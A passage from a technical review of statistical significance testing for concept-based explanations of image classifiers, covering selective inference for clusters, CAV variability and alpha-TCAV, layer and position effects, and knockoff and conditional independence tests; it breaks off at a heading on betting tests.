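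For a cluster found by k-means, the permutation null is false by construction, because the algorithm grouped the segments for having similar activations, which makes them differ from the comparison patches. Rejecting the null therefore provides no new information about the clusters and doesn't show that they matter to the class.

The clusters also come from pictures of the class being explained, so control patches from other classes can differ from them in more than the concept, as in SPACE. Shuffling doesn't remove this difference, because every shuffled group mixes patches from both sources, while the real comparison keeps them apart. Same-class control patches would help. The choice matters because, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) find in *Concept activation vectors*, CAVs can depend strongly on the comparison examples. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods,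 describes comparison with randomly sampled concepts as the typical significance test for concept explanations.

Ranking concepts by measured score also tends to inflate the top score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If 25 clusters all have a true score of 0.5 and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest measured score will average about 0.70. An analyst who reports the top concept and tests it on the same pictures, as if it had been the only candidate, will usually overstate its effect.

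### Why splitting the data isn't always enough

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, review what statisticians do when the data have already suggested the hypothesis. Using the same data to choose a question and answer it is called double dipping. When they clustered simulated data with no real groups, an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the difference between two clusters contained the true difference only 37% of the time. With strongly separated groups, the figure was 91%, because the clustering then finds nearly the same groups in every sample.

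K-means with two clusters will split 100 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution near zero, into halves that average about −0.8 and 0.8. If these had been two groups of 50 chosen in advance, the standard error of their difference would be 0.2. The difference of 1.6 would then be eight standard errors, with a p-value of about $10^{-15}$, even though all the numbers came from one distribution.

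The usual remedy for double dipping is sample splitting, in which a researcher forms the hypothesis on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows that this fails for clusters, because the researcher has to use the new observations' values to assign them to the old clusters. In the example, new numbers above zero would join the upper cluster and those below zero the lower one, and the averages would again be about 0.8 and −0.8. Gao and colleagues assigned test observations by their three nearest neighbours in the training data, and the ordinary test rejected the null hypothesis far too often over 2,000 simulated datasets with no real groups.

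*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) adds that a rare group may be missing from one of the two parts. This could easily happen if only four of 50 pictures of a class show the concept.

### Conditioning on the clusters

Selective inference keeps all the data and changes the p-value instead. Gao and colleagues ask how often the difference between the clusters would be at least as large as the observed one, among only those datasets that would have produced the same clusters:

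$$p = P\big(\lVert \bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_2 \rVert \ge \lVert \bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2 \rVert \;\big|\; \text{clustering } X \text{ gives clusters 1 and 2}\big)$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the observed cluster averages, $\bar{X}_1$ and $\bar{X}_2$ are the averages in a hypothetical new dataset $X$, and the probability assumes the true averages are equal. To make the probability computable, they also hold fixed everything about the data except the distance between the two clusters. They then slide the clusters together or apart and record the distances at which the algorithm would still find them.

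In the example with 100 numbers, suppose the number closest to the boundary is 0.0125 away from it. If each half moved towards the other by more than that, a number would cross the boundary and k-means would return different clusters. The difference must therefore be at least 1.575 for k-means to return the same clusters. The p-value is the probability of at least 8 standard errors divided by the probability of at least 7.875, or about 0.37, so the test correctly finds no significant difference.

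*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extended the method to k-means, the algorithm that ACE uses. There may be an enormous number of ways for k-means to reach a given result, so the test conditions on every intermediate assignment as well as the last one. In simulations without real groups, it rejected the null hypothesis at the intended rate.

The extra conditioning can reduce the test's power. Neufeld and colleagues explain that when the data only just led to a selection, little information is left for testing, and the confidence intervals can be extremely wide. The analyst must also describe the selection precisely. If someone browsed the clusters and picked an interesting one, there is no defined event to condition on.

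Data thinning avoids some of these difficulties by splitting each value instead of the set of observations. For normal data with a known variance, adding random noise of the same variance to a measurement gives one copy, and subtracting that noise from the measurement gives a second, independent copy. The researcher clusters the first copy of the data and tests the second, with each observation keeping its cluster. *Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* (2026) compares thinning with the selective test on 500 simulated datasets per setting. In one setting, thinning rejected the null hypothesis 73% of the time and the selective test 45%, but thinning tests the clusters of the noisy copy, not those of the original data.

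### Applying these ideas to patch concepts

No published study appears to have applied selective inference or data thinning to patch concepts. The nearest case is *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023), which tests the region highlighted by a heatmap technique such as Grad-CAM. Its null hypothesis is that the average pixel value is the same inside and outside the region. Rejecting it shows that the region is brighter or darker than its surroundings, but doesn't show that the network used the region. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) controls the false discovery rate for automatically learned concepts, but it uses knockoffs rather than selective inference or data thinning.

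Chen and Witten's test wouldn't suit ACE without changes. It assumes independent observations whose entries have independent, normal noise of equal and known variance. ACE's segments overlap, up to 145 come from one picture, and in many layers their activations can't be negative. ACE also trims its clusters and discards some after k-means, so the selection involves more than one step. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) develops tests for such sequences. Even a valid test would only show that two clusters have different average activations. A police van's wheel and window clusters could easily pass it even if neither affected the network's prediction.

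Sample splitting is more promising for concept importance than for cluster averages, because a test of importance doesn't need to assign new patches to clusters. An analyst can extract the concept and fit its CAV on one set of pictures, then compute the sensitivities on pictures that didn't influence the CAV. In the earlier version of ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues scored concepts on new pictures of the class, but their significance test still compared scores from repeated runs, so it had the same weakness as TCAV's.

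Counting pictures instead of runs would avoid that weakness. If a fixed CAV has a positive sensitivity for 33 of 50 new pictures, a two-sided binomial test against 0.5 gives a p-value of about 0.03, and retraining the classifier can't lower it. This tests whether the direction raises the logit for more than half of such pictures. A meaningless direction might also raise it for more than half, so the analyst would also need to score random groups of patches from the same class on the same pictures.

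## Why the score changes between runs (alpha-TCAV)

Counting new pictures tests only one CAV. A different set of random photographs would have produced a different CAV, and perhaps 25 positive sensitivities out of 50 instead of 33. Kim and colleagues handled this by repeating the calculation and averaging the scores, but they had no theory of how many photographs or repetitions an analyst needs. Two recent papers provide such a theory, but their recommendations to analysts conflict.

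### How fast a CAV settles

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, $N$, grow. This is realistic, because labelled concept pictures are scarce while random pictures cost almost nothing. They define the variance of a CAV as the sum of the variances of its entries over repeated draws of the random examples:

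$$\mathrm{Var}(v_N) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(v_{N,j})$$

It is zero only if every draw gives the same vector. For CAVs from logistic regression, a common type of linear classifier, they prove that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

where $v_\infty$ is the CAV that an unlimited supply of random examples would give. The variance therefore falls roughly as $1/N$. Ten times as many random examples cut it to a tenth, and the standard deviation to about a third.

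The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The random examples surround the average concept example in every direction of activation space.
- The classifier's constant term shifts at a steady rate as the random examples come to outnumber the concept examples.
- Extreme activations are rare, which is always true if the activations have an upper and a lower limit.
- The CAV converges to a fixed vector.

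Wenkmann and Garreau call the last assumption central. The theorem gives the rate at which a CAV converges if it does converge, but doesn't prove that it will.

They tested the result with $N$ between 10 and 300, computing 50 CAVs at each value and repeating the whole procedure ten times. The tests covered ImageNet pictures, income records and film reviews, as well as models that combine pictures with text. They fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$ to each set of results. The table gives the curves for three texture concepts in an early layer of a ResNet-50, with the variances calculated from those curves.

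| Method for computing the CAV | Fitted variance | At $N = 10$ | At $N = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | $7.24/N + 0.011$ | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | $7.71/N + 0.100$ | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | $3.01/N + 0.488$ | 0.79 | 0.50 |

If the variance fell exactly as $1/N$, it would drop by a factor of 30. With the difference of averages it drops by a factor of 21, which is fairly close, but with the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code, it drops by a factor of only 1.6. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the $1/N$ decline as universal, but these support vector machine results don't fit that. One possible reason is that this method's training is itself random, and extra photographs don't remove that randomness.

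More concept examples also made the CAVs more stable.

### Votes that keep flipping

The variance of the sensitivity for any one zebra picture also falls as $1/N$. In the TCAV score, however, each picture counts as 1 if its sensitivity is positive and 0 if it isn't.

If a picture's true sensitivity, the one it would have with $v_\infty$, is exactly zero, its measured sensitivity is equally likely to be positive or negative, however small the errors are. The picture's vote is therefore 1 with probability $p = 0.5$, and its variance is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. This variance stays the same even if the number of random photographs increases from 30 to 30 million.

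Few real pictures should have a true sensitivity of exactly zero, but many may be close enough for their votes to change between runs. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.02 and the measurement has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. With 100 examples, the vote is positive 58% of the time and its variance is 0.24. Raising that 58% to 98% takes 10,000 examples.

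Using more zebra pictures doesn't necessarily make the score more stable, because they all share one CAV and their values can flip together. Suppose 60 of 100 pictures always count as 1, 20 always count as 0, and 20 are borderline. If the borderline pictures flip independently, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.02. If they all flip together, the score switches between 0.6 and 0.8, and its standard deviation is 0.1.

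Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most settings the score's variance stayed roughly constant while the variance of the CAVs fell. In the ResNet-50 layer, with logistic regression, the fitted curve for the score levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.04, too little to matter for most purposes. But for the concept "female" in the input layer of the income network, with a support vector machine, it levels off at about 0.27, so one run might score 0.7 and the next 0.45.

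The alpha-TCAV paper attributes the plateau largely to borderline pictures. Some of it probably comes from CAVs that haven't converged, since the difference of averages gives a lower plateau, about 0.14, for the same income network and concept. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods may converge to different directions and so have different borderline cases.

Averaging over several CAVs reduces the variance. If an analyst divides the examples into $s$ batches, trains a CAV on each and averages the $s$ scores, the averaged vote has variance $0.25/s$ when the true sensitivity is zero. This method, now called Multi-TCAV, is Kim and colleagues' repetition with a fixed total number of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random images into more and more batches and found that the variance of the average score kept falling. They therefore recommend several runs of modest size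 for stable scores, and one large run only when an analyst needs the CAV itself.

### A soft vote

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues trace the instability to the jump from 0 to 1 at zero sensitivity. They replace the jump with a smooth curve:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S_{C,k}(x)\big)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. A strongly negative sensitivity still gives a vote near 0, and a strongly positive one gives a vote near 1. A sensitivity of zero now gives 0.5. The number $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. A very large $\alpha$ restores the ordinary TCAV score, and an $\alpha$ near zero moves every vote close to 0.5.

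Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and a picture's measured sensitivity varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The curve has a slope of about 0.4 at zero, so the vote varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The ordinary vote would have a standard deviation of 0.5.

The drawback of this stability is that a picture with a true sensitivity of 0.1 would get an average vote of only 0.54, which is hard to tell from no effect. Whether $\alpha = 1$ is too flat depends on the scale of the gradients, which differs between layers and networks, so an analyst needs a rule for choosing $\alpha$.

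### Two values of alpha

Schnoor and colleagues derive two such values from a simple model. For a fixed picture, they assume that the measured sensitivity follows a normal distribution over repeated draws of the examples, with mean $\mu$, the true sensitivity, and a standard deviation $\tau$ that falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$. This is reasonable for large sets of examples, because a difference of averages approaches a normal distribution, and Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem gives the same result for logistic regression. With 20 or 30 examples it is only an approximation. The model also treats $\tau$ as known, although analysts must estimate it in practice.

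The value they consider most principled is

$$\alpha^\dagger = \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

The vote is then $\Phi(S/\tau)$, which equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measured one, if every true value was equally plausible beforehand. The other value copies the average vote of Multi-TCAV with $s$ batches:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\tau\sqrt{s-1}}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and five batches, $\alpha^\dagger$ is 10 and $\alpha^*$ is 5. The table shows what the formulas in *α-TCAV* give in this case for a picture with no true sensitivity and for one with a true sensitivity of 0.1. With no true sensitivity, every method's average vote is 0.5.

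| Method | Standard deviation, $\mu = 0$ | Average vote, $\mu = 0.1$ | Standard deviation, $\mu = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, one CAV | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Multi-TCAV, five CAVs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| α-TCAV, $\alpha^* = 5$ | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| α-TCAV, $\alpha^\dagger = 10$ | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| α-TCAV, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

With either recommended value of $\alpha$, the vote of a neutral picture keeps varying between runs, even as $N$ grows. This is because $\tau$ shrinks and $\alpha$ rises to match, so the 0.29 and the 0.18 do not change. With $\alpha^\dagger$, the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only a fixed $\alpha$ would bring the vote ever closer to 0.5, but a fixed $\alpha$ cannot be interpreted as a probability. Smoothing therefore reduces, but does not remove, the instability that Wenkmann and Garreau found.

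Each picture also needs its own $\tau$, because the uncertainty in the CAV affects pictures with different gradients differently. When the CAV is a difference of averages, $\tau$ is easy to compute. If $z$ is the picture's gradient and $a$ the activation of an example, then

$$\tau^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_C(z \cdot a)}{n_C} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_R(z \cdot a)}{n_R},$$

where $C$ stands for the $n_C$ concept examples and $R$ for the $n_R$ random ones. Suppose both variances are 0.3 and the analyst has 30 striped photographs. With 30 random photographs, $\tau$ is 0.14. With 3,000 it is 0.10, and no number of random photographs can lower it further, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the striped ones.

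### One CAV or several

Schnoor and colleagues recommend putting all the examples into one CAV, which contradicts Wenkmann and Garreau's advice for stable scores. They recommend this because a CAV from a fifth of the examples has five times the variance, so more of its votes have the wrong sign and the average moves towards 0.5. Splitting makes the average vote more stable for borderline pictures but less stable for pictures with a clear effect, such as one with a true sensitivity of 0.3 when $\tau$ is 0.1. One CAV from all the examples gives that picture a positive vote 99.9% of the time. With five smaller CAVs, the average vote is 0.91, and its standard deviation rises from 0.04 to 0.13.

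The smooth vote makes the score steadier without splitting the examples into batches. Under the normal model, Schnoor and colleagues prove that the score with $\alpha^*$ equals the expected Multi-TCAV score given the CAV from all the examples. The Multi-TCAV score also depends on how the examples are randomly split into batches. Averaging over the possible splits leaves the mean unchanged and can't increase the variance. At zero sensitivity, it reduces the variance by about a third.

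The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different types of vote. Several runs stabilise borderline scores under a hard vote, but with a soft vote a single CAV can match Multi-TCAV's average with less variance and less computation. The proof assumes that $\tau$ is known exactly and that the batches are independent. If the analyst uses the same striped photographs in every batch, as Kim and colleagues did, the comparison covers only the variation due to the random photographs.

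Experiments on one dataset support the theory. Schnoor and colleagues used bird photographs with ten attributes and ten species, and a ResNet-18 whose final part they trained three times. With 40, 160 and 400 total examples, they redrew the CAVs 250 times per setting and compared the single CAV with five batches. The score with $\alpha^*$ closely matched the Multi-TCAV average and had the lowest variance of the four methods, while ordinary TCAV had the highest.

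The variance of the class score fell as the number of examples grew for every method, including ordinary TCAV. Wenkmann and Garreau, in contrast, saw a plateau in most settings. Presumably few of the bird pictures had true sensitivities so close to zero that their signs kept flipping between runs.

Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so it adds little for an analyst who only wants to know which attribute matters most. It also can't correct a CAV that converges to the wrong direction. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV for a wing colour may partly represent a species. Compared with a reference that gave each species equal weight, some smoothed scores became slightly less accurate with more examples, because the extra examples brought the CAV closer to a direction that mixed colour with species.

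### A posterior probability and a p-value

With $\alpha^\dagger$, a vote is a posterior probability, the probability of a statement given the data. It is easy to confuse with a p-value because the two numbers are closely related, but a p-value is calculated assuming that the null hypothesis is true.

Suppose a zebra picture has a measured sensitivity of 0.19 and a $\tau$ of 0.1. Its vote is $\Phi(1.9)$, or 0.97. A one-sided test of the null hypothesis that the true sensitivity is zero or negative gives a p-value of 0.03. The vote and this p-value always add to 1 under this model, so the vote contains no information that the one-sided p-value lacks.

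The vote can be read as a probability only by assuming a prior. Schnoor and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats every true sensitivity, however large, as equally plausible before seeing the data. An analyst who expected true sensitivities to lie within about 0.1 of zero could instead use a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, which would lower the posterior probability from 0.97 to 0.91. The p-value would stay at 0.03 because it doesn't depend on a prior.

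A flat prior also gives zero probability to a sensitivity of exactly zero, so the posterior can't show that a concept has no effect. A vote of 0.5 means the sign is unknown. Pictures with no true sensitivity still get a vote above 0.95 in 5% of draws, so treating such votes as discoveries would produce as many false positives as a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Soft votes account for the size of the sensitivity only relative to its error, so a vote near 1, like a small p-value, doesn't necessarily mean a large effect.

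The class score is even harder to interpret because it averages the posterior probabilities of many pictures. A score of 0.9 could mean that every picture has a probability of 0.9, or that nine in ten have a probability near 1 and the rest near 0. The score isn't the probability that stripes matter to the classifier's zebra predictions, and it can't replace a significance test because it doesn't compare the concept with random ones.

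### Layers and related concepts

More examples, a single CAV and a well-chosen $\alpha$ could make a score almost perfectly repeatable in one layer, but the next layer might still give the opposite answer. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs in different layers consistent if a step along the earlier one has the same effect as a step along the later one for every picture. They prove that this is possible only if the layers in between compute a linear function, plus at most a function that repeats with the CAV as its period. The common ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, breaks this condition. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the next layer's input by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves that input at zero.

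They measured the consequences on ImageNet and on Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which they controlled the shape, colour and texture of every object. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the CAVs recognised crosses with over 93% accuracy in both. In a ResNet-50, stripes raised the logits for tigers and leopards in a late layer but had no clear effect in earlier ones.

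Layers rarely contradicted each other completely. Nicolson and colleagues scored the agreement between layers from 0, for an even split, to 1, when all agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 96 pairs of a concept and a class on ImageNet. But at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority in 23% of the Elements cases and 14% of the ImageNet cases. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues ranked ACE's concepts in only one layer.

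A stable score can also reflect a different concept from the one being tested. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and red then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use colour and that the score was misleading. Their evidence shows that the network didn't need red, but it might still have treated red as a hint, since every red object in training was a triangle. Colouring a striped square red and measuring the change in the "striped triangles" logit would test this.

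Nicolson and colleagues' skin-cancer example shows that TCAV scores can be consistent without being meaningful. With random comparison images, the CAVs for medical signs classified new pictures correctly only 50–65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With comparison images in which a doctor had marked the sign as absent, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, now had similar CAVs. Many of the TCAV scores still agreed across layers and were similar with either comparison set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores.

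### Position in the picture

In a convolutional layer, a CAV has a separate group of entries for each position in the grid, and the sensitivity adds up their contributions:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \sum_p z_p \cdot v_{C,p}$$

Here $z_p$ is the part of the gradient at position $p$, and $v_{C,p}$ is the part of the CAV at that position. Nicolson and colleagues map the length of $v_{C,p}$ over the grid to show which positions can affect the score. When all the example pictures had stripes on the left, the CAV was large on the left and close to zero elsewhere. This CAV scored high for a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", while a CAV made from pictures with stripes on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs.

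Even ordinary photographs of stripes gave CAVs with an uneven map. The pattern changed with each set of random images and disappeared in the average of 30 CAVs. Some of the variation between runs therefore comes from the positions that each random set emphasises, which is another reason not to rely on a single small set.

Nicolson and colleagues' result matters for methods that resize or tile patches, although they didn't study patches themselves. ACE enlarges a tyre from the bottom of a picture until it fills the frame. The CAV's entries then represent tyre in the middle of the grid and partly grey padding near the corners. This doesn't match a real picture of a van, where the tyres are at the bottom.

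Tiling puts the feature at every position instead. Suppose sound cast parts have a drilled hole in the upper half, so a dark spot there lowers a network's "defective" logit, while a dark spot in the lower half, such as a pinhole, raises it. In a grid with two positions, let the gradient of that logit along the dark-spot feature be −2 at the top and 1 at the bottom. A CAV from tiled patches weights both positions equally, as $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and gives a sensitivity of about −0.7. A CAV from whole pictures with pinholes in the lower half would be $(0, 1)$ and give a sensitivity of 1. The tiled concept would get a TCAV score of 0 even though real pinholes raise the logit.

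The dense layer that Posada-Moreno and colleagues used for SPACE has no spatial grid, but tiling the patch still repeats its contents across the whole input image. CRAFT averages activations over positions, so its concept directions don't encode where a feature appeared. To test whether position matters, an analyst could paste the same patch into different parts of otherwise identical images, compute a CAV for each location and compare the scores.

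## Testing whether a concept adds information beyond the others (knockoffs and betting)

In Nicolson and colleagues' artificial pictures, red got a high TCAV score for "striped triangles", probably because only triangles could be red. Testing red by itself can't separate its effect from that of the triangles. Two further methods test whether a concept still carries information about the class once the analyst knows the other concepts, instead of whether its score differs from 0.5.

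### Grass and cows

Suppose half of 1,000 pictures show a cow. Grass appears in 80% of the pictures with a cow and in 20% of the rest. A network that does not use grass predicts "cow" for 90% of the pictures with a cow and for 10% of those without.

| Predicted "cow" | With grass | Without grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cow in the picture | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| No cow | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
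| All pictures | 370 of 500 (74%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

Over all pictures, grass goes with a 48-point increase in "cow" predictions. Within each of the first two rows it makes no difference. Statisticians call the prediction and grass conditionally independent given cow:

$$P(\hat{Y} \mid \text{grass}, \text{cow}) = P(\hat{Y} \mid \text{cow})$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the network's output. A permutation test would miss this. Shuffling the grass labels over all 1,000 pictures gives differences around zero, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the real difference of 48 points would look highly significant.

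The conditional randomisation test replaces the labels more carefully, drawing each new value from the concept's distribution given the other concepts (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, 2026, *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*). In the example, a picture with a cow has an 80% chance of getting "grass", and a picture without one has a 20% chance. These artificial labels also produce a difference of about 48 points, because they keep the link between grass and cows. The real difference is therefore unremarkable, and the test correctly finds no sign that the network uses grass. If the network did use grass, the real difference would stand out from the artificial ones.

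The test works only if the analyst knows the 80% and the 20%, or can estimate them well. This is the model-X assumption. The hard part is then modelling how concepts occur together, rather than modelling the network. Some assumption is unavoidable, since *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) cites proofs that no test of conditional independence can control its false positive rate under every possible distribution and still have useful power. Plain independence is easier to test, and *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) notes that strong results exist for it.

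### A fake copy of every concept

In *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues test all concepts together. They give each concept a fake copy, called a knockoff, and select the concepts that predict the class clearly better than their copies do.

Their concepts are numbers that a network computes for a whole picture, not groups of patches. Without concept labels, they train a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. A penalty during training encourages the numbers to vary independently, so one might encode a digit's width and another its colour. With labels such as "beard", they train a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the labelled concepts and then the class from them. In both cases, they learn the concepts on one part of the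 data and run the test on the other.

A knockoff must satisfy two conditions. It must be generated without using the class labels, and swapping any set of concepts with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all concepts and knockoffs unchanged. A shuffled copy of grass would fail the second condition because it would no longer be correlated with cows. A proper knockoff of grass is as strongly correlated with cows as real grass is, so if grass is associated with the class only through cows, its knockoff has the same association.

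When concepts jointly follow a normal distribution, a generator of knockoff copies only has to match their averages, variances and correlations. Xu and colleagues use such a generator for the autoencoder, whose training pushes its values towards a normal distribution. For the labelled concepts, which don't follow a normal distribution, they train a neural network to generate the copies.

They then fit one linear model to the real and fake concepts together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. If $b_j$ is the weight of concept $j$ and $\tilde{b}_j$ the weight of its copy, the statistic is

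$$W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde{b}_j|.$$

For a concept that adds nothing, the copy does as well as the original, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values is therefore an estimate of how many large positive values arose by chance. The threshold for a target FDR of $q$ uses this estimate:

$$\tau = \text{the smallest } t \text{ with } \frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

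Here $N_-(t)$ is the number of concepts whose statistic $W_j$ is at most $-t$, $N_+(t)$ is the number with $W_j \ge t$, and $t$ ranges over the nonzero values of $|W_j|$. The method selects every concept with $W_j \ge \tau$.

Suppose eight concepts have the values 5, 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, −1 and 0.5.

| $t$ | Concepts at or below $-t$ | Concepts at or above $t$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
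| 1 | 1 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

At a target of 0.2, the smallest $t$ that qualifies is 2, and the method selects six concepts. At a target of 0.1, no $t$ qualifies, so it selects none. The numerator is never below 1, so a target of 0.1 requires at least ten selected concepts, however large their values of $W$.

### Artificial labels, coloured digits and faces

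Nobody knows which concepts matter in a real dataset, so Xu and colleagues first tested knockoffs on artificial class labels. They computed concepts for pictures from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces, and chose a few concepts at random to be important. A weighted sum of these few, plus noise, determined each picture's class. Over ten trials, knockoffs kept the FDR below the target of 0.1, both with and without concept labels, and detected more of the important concepts as the signal grew stronger. Selecting every concept with a nonzero weight in a penalised model, without knockoffs, usually gave an FDR above 0.1.

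The experiment confirms that the procedure works when its assumptions hold. It is an easy test, because the artificial classes came from the same kind of linear model that the method fits.

With real classes, knockoffs selected over 80% of the concepts. In the first task, which was to recognise artificially coloured handwritten digits, these included colour and brightness, which shouldn't help identify a digit. Xu and colleagues call these false positives, but also explain that almost every learned value depends slightly on the class. If the value labelled "colour" also contains some information about shape, the test correctly selected a mislabelled concept.

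Their remedy keeps the same test but adds a penalty during concept learning so that the linear model relies on fewer numbers. With this penalty, knockoffs still selected shape and width but dropped colour and brightness. As a check, they varied one number at a time, rebuilt the picture and recorded how often a separate digit classifier changed its prediction. Knockoffs tended to select the numbers that changed the prediction most often. For predicting gender from faces, the concepts that knockoffs selected most consistently included "no beard" and "wearing earrings", but knockoffs also often selected "young" and "blond hair".

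The response variable in this method is the true class label, and Xu and colleagues train the linear model on the concepts, so the method does not test a fixed classifier. On photographs of cows, for example, grass would pass if it helped to predict the label "cow", even if an analyst's network never used grass. To explain an existing network, the analyst would have to replace the true labels with that network's logits.

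Xu and colleagues count a concept as unimportant if its weight is zero in the best linear model, which can happen even when the concept is not conditionally independent of the class. Suppose a factory network classifies a part as defective when it is unusually bright or unusually dark. The two effects could cancel and give brightness a weight of zero, even though the classification depends on brightness.

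### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to a small language model, Pythia-70M. Its sparse autoencoder has 32,768 features, and he kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the method selected 129 features as informative about whether a sentence was positive. With 129 selected features, the threshold formula allows at most 11 features with equally large negative values.

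He concludes more than the method supports. He writes that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false, but the FDR is an average over repetitions, and any one list can contain a higher share. He also treats the unselected 75% as noise, although a feature can miss the threshold because its effect is too weak to detect with the sample. He regards the features with the most negative values as misleading, but under this method some features that add nothing should also have such values.

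A larger concern is that Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, while a sparse feature is zero most of the time. One of his top three features was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A normally distributed copy takes small positive and negative values almost everywhere, so it doesn't resemble the original, and the FDR guarantee no longer follows. As in Xu and colleagues' experiments, the response was the true label, so even a flawless test would show only that a feature carries information about sentiment.

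With a single set of copies, the selected list also depends partly on chance, because another random draw gives a different list. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) repeats the draw and combines the results in a way that still controls the FDR. Enkhbayar used one random seed.

### Three null hypotheses for a fixed network

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test the analyst's actual network. They measure how much of concept $j$ a picture contains by taking the dot product $Z_j$ of the picture's activation $H$ and the concept's direction $c_j$. The direction can be a CAV, but in their experiments with real photographs it comes from networks such as CLIP, which turn a word like "stripes" into a direction without any example pictures.

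Their global null hypothesis is that the output is independent of the concept:

$$\hat{Y} \perp Z_j$$

In the cow example this is false for grass. The global conditional null adds the other concepts on the analyst's list, $Z_{-j}$:

$$\hat{Y} \perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}$$

This one is true for grass if "cow" is on the list.

The local conditional null concerns a single picture. Let $S$ be some of the other concepts, and let $z$ hold the amounts of each concept in this picture. The analyst draws activations that share the picture's amounts of the concepts in $S$, and further activations that also share its amount of concept $j$. The network computes an output for each. Under the null hypothesis, the two groups of outputs have the same distribution:

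$$g(\tilde{H}_{S \cup \{j\}}) \overset{d}{=} g(\tilde{H}_S), \qquad \tilde{H}_C \sim P(H \mid Z_C = z_C)$$

For an image of a cow on a beach, the analyst might compare outputs for activations that match the image's level of cow with outputs for activations that also match its low level of grass.

The local version extends the explanation randomisation test (XRT). The earlier method SHAP-XRT is also based on XRT and connects such tests to Shapley values. XRT replaces one part of the input with values drawn from that part's distribution given the rest of the picture, runs the network again, and tests whether the distribution of outputs changes. For a police van, the replaced part could be the lettering on its side. Filling that gap with something plausible for a van usually takes a large generative model. Sampling 20 concept values takes much less computation than sampling thousands of pixels.

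A test of independence and a gradient can give different results, even for a linear network. Take a layer with one number for cow and one for grass, and a logit equal to the cow number. A step towards grass leaves the logit unchanged, so the sensitivity is zero. But the two numbers rise together over many pictures, so the logit and grass are dependent. Teneggi and Sulam prove that when the layer has three or more numbers, zero sensitivity doesn't imply independence, and independence doesn't imply zero sensitivity. In the cow example, the global conditional test gives the same result as the gradient, because grass adds no information about the logit once the cow number is known.

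### A bet against the null hypothesis

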